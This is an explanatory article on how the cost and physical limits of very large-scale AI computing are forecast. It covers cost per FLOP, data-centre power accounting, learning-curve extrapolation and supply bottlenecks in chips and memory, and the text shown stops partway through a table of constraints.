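# The cost and limits of computation at very large scales: how they are forecast

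## What a unit of computation costs today

The cost of computation is the value of the equipment, buildings, electricity and labour needed to perform a given amount of arithmetic by machine. For most of the history of computing, this cost fell quickly and the industry stayed small relative to the rest of the economy, so few people tried to forecast what would happen if it grew very large. Because of artificial intelligence, a data centre (a building or campus full of processors) can now draw as much electricity as a large city and cost tens of billions of dollars. Economists, chip engineers and physicists have therefore begun to ask what computation would cost if there were thousands or even trillions of times more of it, and which shortage or law of physics would stop the expansion first. Any answer starts from what a unit costs now, and that figure needs care because two valid estimates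 for the same machines can differ by a factor of twenty.

### Operations, precision and utilisation

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak rate of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so it would perform about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour at full speed.

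That peak applies to 8-bit numbers. Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to represent each number, and halving it usually doubles the operations per second, so a count of FLOP with no stated precision can easily be off by a factor of two or four. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the supply of computing, counts 8-bit operations because AI companies now widely use them to train and run models. It converts every chip into "H100-equivalents" on that basis. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. All the figures that follow are for 8-bit operations.

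Real machines perform fewer operations than their peak because chips wait for data from memory or from other chips, and software never keeps every circuit busy. The share of peak operations that a machine actually performs is its utilisation. The same word also describes the share of its power capacity that a data centre draws over a year. Epoch AI's model of data-centre costs sets this second share at 71%, the average of four estimates.

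### What counts as a gigawatt

Energy efficiency, measured in FLOP/J, is the number of operations performed per joule of electricity. A watt is one joule per second, so a machine that draws one gigawatt (10⁹ watts) at 10¹² FLOP/J runs at 10²¹ FLOP/s.

The energy used per computation depends on whether power is measured at the chip or for the whole site. In data centres built around Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI estimates that at peak a server draws 1.53 times as much power as the AI chips inside it. Switches and management computers multiply that by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it again by 1.4. The site therefore draws 2.44 times as much power as its AI chips, which use only about 41% of the total, and the efficiency on a chip's data sheet is 2.44 times the site's efficiency.

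Engineers express the last step as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a facility's total power to the power of its computing equipment. Cooling is the main part of this overhead. The value of 1.4 is for a site at its peak. Yearly averages are lower, and Epoch AI's cost model uses 1.14. Google and Meta, which run some of the most efficient sites, spend roughly 7–10% of their electricity on cooling, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). A "one-gigawatt data centre" can therefore mean one gigawatt of computing equipment (its "IT power") or one gigawatt at the grid connection, and the first is considerably bigger.

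Based on SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, 10¹² FLOP/J is a better round figure for the power of today's computing equipment than for the power of a whole site. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, a peak of about 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives its IT power as about 946 megawatts, which implies a peak of 2.3 × 10¹² FLOP per joule of IT power. Sustaining 10¹² would therefore require a utilisation of about 43%, which is high but within the range that well-run training jobs reach. If total site power is 1.4 times IT power, sustaining 10¹² FLOP per joule of site power would require a utilisation of about 61%, which looks optimistic.

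### The cost formula

With these terms the accounting fits on one line:

**cost per FLOP = (yearly capital charge on chips and buildings + yearly electricity + yearly upkeep) ÷ FLOP performed per year**

Electricity is the power drawn, times the hours in a year, times the price. Upkeep covers repairs, staff, water and taxes. The capital charge needs more explanation, since an owner pays for chips once and uses them for years. The amortised cost of a piece of equipment is its purchase price, including the return on the capital tied up in it, spread over the work it does in its life. Accountants obtain the yearly charge by multiplying the price by a capital recovery factor:

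**capital recovery factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)**

Here r is the yearly return that investors require and n is the life of the equipment in years. Epoch AI arrives at 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings. Servers bought for $100 therefore cost their owner $24 a year. Dividing the price evenly over five years, with no return to investors, would give $20. Buildings carry a lower charge per dollar because they outlast several generations of chips. Land does not wear out, so Epoch AI charges only the return its owner could have earned by investing the money elsewhere.

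The estimated cost of training a model can differ by a factor of twenty depending on whether it uses the hardware's purchase price or its amortised cost. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the hardware used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire. They put the amortised hardware and energy cost of the final training run at $40 million, because the run used up only a small part of the machines' value. The amortised figure is the right one for calculating cost per FLOP, though a company entering the business has to raise the full purchase price.

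### A one-gigawatt example

The research organisation Forethought estimates that a grid-connected data centre with one gigawatt of computing costs $37.6 billion over a five-year cycle, including $25.6 billion for computing hardware. The total also includes five years of energy, staff, maintenance and taxes, and a quarter of the other construction costs, which Forethought spreads over 20 years.

At a sustained 10¹² FLOP/J, the site performs 10²¹ FLOP every second. Over five years, or about 1.58 × 10⁸ seconds, it performs about 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Dividing that by $37.6 billion gives about **4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar**, roughly what one H100 could do in 35 minutes at its peak rate.

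Hardware accounts for 68% of the total cost and electricity for about 6%. Drawing one gigawatt for five years uses about 44 million megawatt-hours, which costs $2.2 billion at $50 per megawatt-hour. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the cost per FLOP.

| Change to the baseline | Yearly cost | FLOP per dollar | Change in cost per FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7.5 billion | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | n/a |
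| Hardware at half the price | $5.0 billion | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | −34% |
| Hardware at twice the price | $12.6 billion | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | +68% |
| Hardware lasts 3 years | $10.9 billion | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ | +45% |
| Hardware lasts 7 years | $6.1 billion | 5.2 × 10¹⁸ | −19% |
| Electricity is free | $7.1 billion | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ | −6% |
| Electricity at $100 per MWh | $8.0 billion | 4.0 × 10¹⁸ | +6% |
| Electricity at $150 per MWh | $8.4 billion | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | +12% |
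| Site runs at 71% of capacity | $7.4 billion | 3.0 × 10¹⁸ | +38% |

Doubling the price of hardware raises the cost of a unit of computation more than ten times as much as doubling the price of power. Leaving the machines idle 29% of the time also raises it far more than expensive electricity does, because the owner has already paid for them. The $150 row assumes a high electricity price by American standards. Epoch AI's average for industrial electricity, weighted by where developers build, is about $83. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an Investing.com article on the analyst Rasgon's estimates, also uses $150 and treats the resulting bill of about $1.3 billion a year as modest compared with the capital outlay.

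Hardware life depends on how quickly newer chips improve, since most chips still work when their owners retire them. Forethought assumes a life of about five years because new chips deliver 5–10 times the performance per watt every few years, and at some point an old chip is no longer worth the space it takes up. If that progress slowed, chips would be worth running for longer and each year of ownership would cost less. This saving would offset only part of the loss from slower progress, and failures would eventually limit how long chips could be kept. Forethought takes a failure rate of roughly 9% a year from a cluster of 16,384 chips that Meta operated. It also keeps the hardware cost at $25.6 billion in every scenario, which leaves out replacements for failed chips. Replacing them all at full price could add up to $2.3 billion a year.

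The baseline also leaves out a return to investors, since its $25.6 billion is only a purchase price. Applying Epoch AI's factor of 0.24 to include that return raises the hardware charge to $6.1 billion a year and the five-year total to about $42.7 billion. Epoch AI's own model of a one-gigawatt site, which also includes a return, gives $8.5 billion a year, or $42.5 billion over five years. The match is closer than the two sets of inputs justify, but it does suggest that the totals are accurate to within perhaps 25%. Epoch AI's inputs imply an electricity share of about 7%. Its model is just as sensitive to hardware life, with a yearly cost of about $13 billion if computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. At 71% of capacity and the same 10¹² FLOP/J, its figures give about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. The value of 4 × 10¹⁸ is therefore favourable, because it assumes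 a busy site and leaves out the cost of capital, but it is accurate enough for questions about factors of a thousand.

Because electricity's share is only 6%, an owner can afford to waste a good deal of it to get more work out of the chips. The best balance between electricity use and chip output shifts as hardware gets cheaper.

### Cost and price

The discussion above takes the price of hardware as given, but that price can differ from the cost of production. A chip's production cost is the value of the materials, factory time and labour that go into it, and the seller keeps whatever the buyer pays above that. Part of this margin may be scarcity rent, which the seller earns because supply cannot expand in time, and part may reflect a strong market position. Outsiders find it hard to tell the two apart while demand continues to exceed supply.

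The gap is large. Nvidia sells most of its chips to other companies at a high margin, while Google and Amazon design their own and pay manufacturing partners to produce them. For the last quarter of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought about 2.5 times as much peak performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. The comparison flatters Google, as Epoch AI points out, because it sets something close to a procurement cost against a market price. The chips also differ in design, so one cannot read the whole gap as margin. Still, it makes the "half price" row of the table quite realistic. Competition among chip sellers could cut the cost per FLOP by a third with no technical progress at all. (What the money pays for inside the chip, and how much of it goes on memory, is a matter for the economics of chip factories.)

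A renter's price per FLOP includes the cloud company's margin as well as the chip designer's. Cottier and colleagues priced the same kinds of training run at cloud rental rates and got figures about twice as high, on average, as the amortised cost of hardware and energy.

Prices matter most over the next five years because they determine who can afford to build what, and scarcity can push them well above production cost. For a build-out that lasts decades, the resource cost is the better guide because new factories and competitors have time to appear.

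### Binding constraints

The formula describes cost when every input is for sale, which is sometimes not the case. A data centre needs chips, power, cooling and a building in fairly fixed proportions, so the scarcest of them limits total capacity. If the world has enough chips for 10 gigawatts of new data centres but enough power for only 8, it gets 8 gigawatts, and the remaining chips sit in warehouses. Power is then the binding constraint, meaning that more of any other input alone would not raise the total. Once someone supplies the missing power, whichever input runs short next becomes the binding constraint.

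Electricity makes up only 6% of the bill in the example, but a site cannot run without it. If chips worth $25.6 billion wait a year for a grid connection, they lose about a fifth of a five-year working life. That loss is worth $5.1 billion, more than twice the electricity bill for all five years, so an owner in that position would be willing to pay several times the normal price to get power sooner.

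Forethought uses this reasoning against the common claim that energy will be the binding constraint on AI. Waits for a grid connection reach five years in many parts of the United States, and gas turbine makers have long backlogs. But turbine makers can expand, and developers can build private power systems from gas, solar panels and batteries. Forethought's five-year total with on-site solar and gas backup is $36.8 billion, slightly less than on the grid. With solar panels and enough batteries to do without gas, the total is $42.5 billion, 13% more than on the grid. If those figures are right, a shortage of grid power adds expense and some delay but doesn't put a ceiling on computing. The argument is weakest on speed, because a cost estimate for one private power system doesn't establish that manufacturers could equip a hundred of them in the same year. A power shortage that spending can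 end within a decade can still limit computing for the next three years, so claims about what limits computing are hard to judge without a date.

### The present scale

In November 2026 the largest operating AI data centre was the New Carlisle site that Amazon built for Anthropic, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 followed with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI infers these numbers from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The one-gigawatt example is about the size of a real site. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

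The world's AI computing used tens of gigawatts in mid-2026. Epoch AI compares this with New York State's peak demand, about 31 gigawatts, and 30 gigawatts is a reasonable round figure for current use.

AI computing power is growing very fast by the standards of heavy industry. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that it grew faster in 2023, the first year after ChatGPT's release, at roughly sixfold. The computing power of the largest single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, as companies concentrate their chips in fewer places. Electrical power grows more slowly than computing power because each generation of chips does more computation per joule. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data-centre power tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, while its computing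 power grew about fourfold each year.

Watts are better than FLOP/s for defining "very large" computation, because the definition doesn't have to change when chips improve. Four power levels span the range that forecasters discuss.

| Reference point | Power in watts | Multiple of AI's use in 2026 | FLOP/s at today's 10¹² FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigawatts | 10¹¹ | about 3 | 10²³ |
| 1 terawatt | 10¹² | about 30 | 10²⁴ |
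| 1 petawatt | 10¹⁵ | about 30,000 | 10²⁷ |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | about 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10³⁸ |

Forethought cites forecasts of perhaps a hundred gigawatts of construction on the ground by 2030. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts of primary energy today, so a terawatt is about a twentieth of that total and a petawatt is fifty times it. Using a petawatt would therefore be a matter for the whole planet as well as the industry. The Sun's output is the upper limit for a civilisation that stays around it. Existing cost estimates for computing in space cover the first few gigawatts in orbit and are of little use for estimating the cost of a project of that size.

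At today's prices, 100 gigawatts of computing would cost about $750 billion a year, a large but imaginable sum. A terawatt would cost $7.5 trillion a year, around 6% of world economic output, and a petawatt would cost $7,500 trillion a year, some sixty times world output. Nobody will build a petawatt at those prices, so any forecast that reaches that scale depends on computing hardware becoming vastly cheaper, the economy becoming vastly larger, or both.

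## Extrapolating prices from past trends

The simplest way to forecast the price of computing is to measure how fast it has fallen and assume the fall will continue. At today's prices, a petawatt of computing would cost some sixty times world output, so forecasts at that scale depend heavily on how long the fall continues. Forecasters mainly use two formulas, one relating the fall in cost to time and the other relating it to how much an industry has produced. They fit the past about equally well but can give very different forecasts for a build-out much faster than any on record.

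### Two formulas

The time-based formula generalises Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In the general form, the cost of one unit of a product falls by the same percentage every year:

**cost in year t = B × e⁻ᵐᵗ**

Here B is the initial cost and m is the exponential rate of decline per year. If m is 0.3, the cost falls by 26% each year. In this formula, the cost does not depend on how much the industry builds.

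Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane manufacturing, replaces time with cumulative production, the total number of units made so far:

**cost after x units = B × x⁻ʷ**

B is now the cost of the first unit, and w measures how strongly cost responds to cumulative production. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2⁻ʷ. The fraction saved per doubling, 1 − 2⁻ʷ, is the learning rate. The usual explanation is that engineers and workers get better at making a thing by making more of it.

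At a learning rate of 20% (a w of about 0.32), each doubling of cumulative output multiplies cost by 0.8. A thousandfold rise in cumulative output is almost exactly ten doublings, so it leaves about 11% of the original cost (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). Another thousandfold rise, to a million times the original output, would bring the cost down to about 1.2%.

### Why past data rarely separate them

If cumulative production x grows exponentially at a rate g, it is proportional to eᵍᵗ, and Wright's law makes cost proportional to e⁻ʷᵍᵗ. This is the Moore's law formula with m = w × g, so the two laws give the same curve when growth is steady. Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and the relationship w = m ÷ g is now named after him.

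The relationship holds well in practice. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) measured all three quantities separately for 51 products and technologies. Four of these show the range of results, including DRAM, the standard working memory of computers.

| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Yearly growth in cumulative output | w, measured directly | w, from m ÷ g |
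|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disk drives | 45% | 84% | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Transistors | 39% | 79% | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| DRAM | 36% | 89% | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Primary aluminium | 2% | 10% | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Yearly production can vary a lot, but cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out those changes. For most products it grows at an almost steady exponential rate, so statisticians can barely distinguish the effect of experience from the effect of time. Lafond and colleagues show that Wright's law has a real chance of outperforming a time-based forecast only when the growth of production fluctuates a lot.

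The laws give different forecasts as soon as output growth changes. The table covers a hypothetical product with a 20% learning rate whose output has been growing 2.5-fold a year, the recent pace for AI computing power. Each figure is the cost after five more years, as a share of today's.

| Yearly production from now on | Rise in cumulative output | Cost under Moore's law | Cost under Wright's law |
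|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | 98-fold | 23% | 23% |
| Stops growing | 5.6-fold | 23% | 57% |
| Grows fivefold a year | 1,800-fold | 23% | 9% |

For very large build-outs, the main disagreement is over whether Wright's law describes a cause, so that making more units lowers the cost of each. If it does, a crash programme would make its own chips cheaper, and costs would level off once the industry reached its full size. But a fall in price can also raise demand, and therefore production, which would produce the same curve. Lafond and colleagues leave this problem aside, though they cite studies of technologies that improved rapidly before anyone made many units. A forecaster who counts on scale to cut costs is therefore assuming a causal link that a good statistical fit does not establish.

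### Testing the formulas on the past

Researchers can check such formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data available up to some past year, forecasting the years that followed and comparing the forecasts with what happened. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues did this in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data each. They tried six formulas and dropped one that combined time with cumulative production, because it fitted past data well but forecast badly.

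Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula based only on yearly production, which would be right if costs fell only through economies of scale, did worse in short-range forecasts. Nagy and colleagues take this as a sign that learning matters as well as scale. The differences between formulas were small compared with the differences between technologies.

The forecast error, measured as the square root of the gap between the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome, starts at about 0.17 and rises by roughly 0.025 for each year of the forecast. This means a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty.

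Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, concentrated on the Moore's law form and on how much error to expect. They started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, which left 53. For each one they estimated the trend from only five yearly changes in cost, then forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with reality. They treated cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year's cost equals the previous year's plus the average trend plus a random shock, all in logarithms. Their formula for the expected squared error is, to a close approximation:

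**squared error ∝ τ + τ²/m**

In this formula τ is the number of years ahead and m is now the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ term comes from yearly shocks that accumulate, and the τ²/m term, which grows much faster, comes from error in the estimated trend. With five years of history the two terms are equal at a horizon of five years, but at twenty years the error in the trend accounts for 80% of the squared error. Actual errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but they were larger overall than predicted until Farmer and Lafond allowed for shocks that carry over from one year to the next.

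Their method, applied to transistor costs, gives some idea of the best forecast a long record can offer. These costs fell by about 39% a year for nearly four decades. Extending that trend for twenty years gives a 22,000-fold fall, with a standard deviation of a factor of about six in either direction. A forecaster could be confident that costs would fall enormously, but would have little idea whether the fall would be 4,000-fold or 130,000-fold.

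Several features of these tests make the method look more accurate than it is. The data come largely from published studies of cost declines, and people tend to write such studies about products that got cheaper. The 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond removed include crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity, and a forecaster in 1970 would not have known to leave out nuclear power. Lafond and colleagues also tested Wright's law using the true figures for future production, which no real forecaster has, and it still only slightly outperformed Moore's law. Even so, Farmer and Lafond found that progress at long horizons tended to be a little slower than forecast. The tests also extend only twenty years ahead, so they offer little support for a projection to 2100.

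### AI chip prices since 2023

The price record for the chips that AI companies buy is short. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, after inflation. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. The estimate weights each of 24 chips by how much buyers spent on it, so it reflects the whole market rather than just the best product on sale. It measures performance as operations multiplied by the number of bits in each, so running twice as fast on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement.

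The 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66% a year. That range matters little over one year, but over ten years it gives gains from 22-fold to 160-fold. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, if the trend were estimated from three yearly changes, about three-quarters of the squared error in a ten-year forecast would come from error in that estimate.

The fall was also very uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's successor to the H100 generation. A forecaster would have seen stagnation in June 2024 and rapid growth in late 2025. Comparing the first quarter of the series with the last gives about 40% a year instead of 49%.

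The series partly reflects factors other than technical progress. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with American limits on exports to China, delivers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, and billions of dollars of H20 sales lowered the average in 2024. A cut in Nvidia's margin would raise the average and look like rapid technical progress, but that gain could happen only once.

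Sahal's relationship gives a rough learning rate from these figures. If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year while performance per dollar grows 49%, then w is about 0.44 and the learning rate is 26%. Including the sixfold growth of 2023 lowers the learning rate to about 20%. If growth in computing power sold slowed to 25% a year, Wright's law with the 26% learning rate would eventually predict only about 10% more performance per dollar each year, while Moore's law would still predict 49%. Three years of data, all from a boom, cannot show which law is right.

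### Cotra's projection to 2100

The best-known attempt to project these prices over many decades is in a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The "biological anchors" report used comparisons with the brain and with evolution to guess how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system. To estimate when someone could afford that much computation, it needed a price for computation in every year of the century.

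*Transformative AI and Compute* summarises a report in which Cotra assumed that operations per dollar would double every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold improvement by 2100. The forecast followed a logistic curve, an S-shape that looks exponential at first and flattens as it nears a ceiling. A millionfold improvement is six orders of magnitude (factors of ten), half as many as computing had gained in the previous sixty years. Cotra acknowledged that this forecast was probably the least informed part of the model.

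She supported the early part of the curve with an engineering argument for a 144-fold gain over about twenty years. Better transistors would contribute a factor of 3, and chip designs suited to deep learning, with lower-precision arithmetic and faster links between chips, a factor of 6. The remaining factor of 8 would come later, from lower prices, as progress in design slowed. Each design would stay on the market for longer, so chipmakers could spread their research costs over more years of sales, and production would benefit from scale and specialisation. These savings would partly offset the slowdown, but they are also finite.

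Cotra's rate, which implies a fourfold gain in performance per dollar over five years, has been close to accurate. By Epoch AI's figures, the leading AI chip of 2025, Nvidia's GB300, gives about 3.7 times as much performance per dollar as the leading chip of 2020, Nvidia's A100. Users who also switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers got about seven times as many operations for their money. Prices fell faster over a longer period. The GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 of 2016, a doubling every 1.7 years.

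Price data so far provide little evidence for or against Cotra's cap of a millionfold gain. Performance per dollar has risen 3.7-fold, which is less than a tenth of the way to the cap on a logarithmic scale. At that stage, a logistic curve with a distant ceiling looks almost the same as one with no ceiling. If performance per dollar kept growing by 49% a year, it would pass the cap in the mid-2050s. Forecasters have to explain how progress would continue beyond the cap if they reject it, or what would stop progress there if they accept it. Price data can't provide either explanation, and the physical limits on energy efficiency are more relevant.

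### The price of an operation and the price of a capability

AI buyers usually want an answer or a finished piece of work, and the price of that has fallen much faster than the price of a FLOP. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, reaching 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

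Cheaper chips explain only a small part of this. A gain of 49% a year is about a sixth of a 13-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from models that need fewer operations to give an equally good answer, and from competition between sellers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) isolates the effect of more efficient models by looking only at openly available ones, where competition leaves less room for high margins, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. It finds that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* sets beside two similar estimates. At that rate, the computation needed for an equally good answer would halve every seven or eight months. Cotra had assumed that halving would take two to three years, so her model was much further off on algorithms than on hardware.

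Estimates of how fast capability prices fall depend heavily on what is measured. *The Price of Progress* cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold a year on one mathematics benchmark to a thousandfold at some performance levels. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a newly reached level of performance falls by 66% a quarter at first but by 32% a quarter two years later, perhaps because the first seller can briefly charge a premium. Extending the early rate for a decade would therefore greatly overstate the decline.

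These prices may not cover costs. Nils Lehr, commenting on the article, pointed out that AI companies have made large losses, so investors may be paying for part of the decline in prices. Another commenter argued that the cost of completed work includes failed attempts and human checking, and probably falls more slowly than the cost of a benchmark answer.

Infrastructure forecasts should use the price of a FLOP, because cheaper answers don't make chips, buildings or power cheaper, and users have so far responded to cheap AI by wanting more and better AI. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, shows the computation used to train leading language models growing fivefold a year and the cost of training growing 3.5-fold. Dividing the first rate by the second shows that computation per dollar grows about 1.4-fold a year, which is close to the trend in chip prices and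 far below 13-fold.

Even the FLOP is an imperfect unit, because running AI models also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Jason Li estimates, in research listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A series based on FLOP alone misses this extra growth, and would also miss a decline caused by scarce memory.

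### Where extrapolation fails

Both formulas allow cost to approach zero, but every real product requires materials and energy, which cost money. These costs barely show up in past data while they are a small share of the total, but they become most of it as everything else gets cheaper.

Suppose that everything in a data centre except electricity became 20% cheaper per watt with each doubling of output. Growing from 30 gigawatts to a petawatt takes about 15 doublings, which would cut those costs per watt to 3.5% of their original level. A petawatt's yearly bill for equipment, buildings and upkeep would fall from nearly sixty times world output to about twice world output. But its electricity, at $50 per megawatt-hour, would still cost about $440 trillion a year, or three and a half times world output. **Electricity would grow from 6% of the total cost to nearly two-thirds.** More efficient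 chips would do more work with a petawatt, but only cheaper electricity could reduce the power bill.

The example is generous in assuming a falling price per watt, because the record directly supports only a falling price per operation. Individual chips have become more expensive. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times the launch price of the P100 after inflation, but it does 200 times the work, so its price per operation is lower. Similarly, cumulative transistor output grew more than a billionfold while Wright's law held, but mostly because each transistor shrank, not because the industry used a billion times as much silicon. A build-out that needs thousands of times more factories and material would require a kind of growth that the transistor record doesn't cover.

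Materials can also stop a price from falling. Farmer and Lafond note that the inflation-adjusted price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend, despite improvements in mining. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States roughly doubled or tripled over the period they examined. For decades, expert forecasts of that cost were too low by about a factor of three.

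A change of technology can break a trend in either direction. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes how the speed of ordinary processors kept pace with the number of transistors until about 2005 and then fell behind. AI researchers avoided that slowdown by moving to graphics processors, which carry out many simple calculations at once and happened to suit neural networks. A forecast extrapolated from processor speeds in 2005 would have missed the slowdown, and one extrapolated from the slowdown in 2010 would have missed the gains from graphics processors. Farmer and Lafond answer that their data already include breaks like these, which were not large or frequent enough to ruin the forecasts. That is reassuring for an average technology over twenty years, but less so for AI chips, because moving to specialised hardware yields a large gain only once and further gains need another source.

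Prices can also rise for a few years, as memory prices have done recently because factories could not keep up with demand. The price of DRAM fell by 36% a year on average, but the yearly change varied so much that one would expect an increase in about one year in eight. A doubling in one year would be much rarer, about three standard deviations from the average change.

How such a rise affects the forecast depends on the statistical model. Nagy and colleagues fitted a fixed trend line, which implies that the price will eventually return to it. Farmer and Lafond used a random walk, in which shocks are permanent and the decline resumes from the new, higher level. They found the random walk more accurate, especially at short range. After a shortage, though, there is good economic reason to expect prices to return at least partly to the trend, because high prices fund new factories. Solar panel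 prices similarly rose for several years in the 2000s because materials were expensive, then fell again. Even if memory prices later return to the trend, a company that needs memory next year has to pay the higher price, and over a five-year forecast such a rise can outweigh the long-run trend.

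## Chip factories, memory and construction times

The recent rise in memory prices began with a shortage of factories, and similar shortages can occur at every stage of making an AI chip. One stage has a single supplier, and a handful of companies control each of the others. How fast these companies expand will largely determine how fast computing can grow over the next five years.

### From lithography machine to finished chip

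Chipmakers build circuits on wafers, discs of silicon 30 centimetres across. A lithography machine uses light to project a pattern onto the wafer, other machines etch or deposit material to match it, and the cycle repeats for each layer of the circuit. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. In a March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis put their price at $300–400 million each. Each machine produces the light by firing a laser at droplets of tin, then focuses it with about 18 curved mirrors. ASML builds and tests the machine, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it there, which takes many months.

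ASML can grow only as fast as its suppliers. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Carl Zeiss, the main supplier of the mirrors, work on them, and new staff need long training. In July 2026 ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at about 65 standard EUV machines. It planned to increase this by 30% in 2027, to about 85, and was looking into another 30% increase in 2028, to about 110. Hsiao (2026) reported in *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* that the company could do this without new clean rooms, the dust-free halls used for such work.

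TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces about 90% of the world's advanced logic wafers, which carry the circuits that do the arithmetic. A wafer from its 3-nanometre process (the name of a generation, no longer a measurement) goes through about 70 lithography steps, 20 of them using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Epoch AI estimates that logic production happens about 16 weeks before a finished AI chip ships. Once a factory, or "fab", is at full capacity, the main delay is building another. Patel gives a construction time of two to three years, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives three to five.

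High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. HBM is made of DRAM but needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. One stack of the latest type moves about 2.5 terabytes a second across some 13 millimetres of the processor's edge, compared with around 0.1 for ordinary memory in the same space. Because the processor's edge is limited, switching to ordinary memory would leave most of the arithmetic circuits idle. The memory makers lost money in 2023 and built few new fabs for several years. Patel expects the fabs now under construction to add no meaningful capacity until late 2027 or 2028.

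The last stage is advanced packaging. TSMC's process for it, CoWoS, places logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Packaging is much simpler than making the chips, and TSMC has expanded it quickly, from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later.

According to Patel, filling one gigawatt of data centre with Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, takes about 55,000 wafers from the 3-nanometre process, 6,000 from the older 5-nanometre process and 170,000 wafers of memory. A buyer who cannot get the matching memory has no use for extra logic wafers.

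### The bottleneck audit

A bottleneck audit turns this observation into a forecast. The forecaster projects how much computing people will want by some date, estimates separately how much of each input suppliers could deliver by then, and works out the output each input would allow:

**possible output = the smallest, over all inputs, of (supply × share available for AI ÷ amount needed per unit of output)**

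If the result exceeds projected demand, growth can continue on trend. Otherwise the input with the smallest value is the binding constraint.

The best-known example is a 2024 study in which Epoch AI examined four constraints to judge whether the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's training run.

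| Constraint | Largest training run it would allow in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chip manufacturing | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Signal delays within the machine | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² FLOP |

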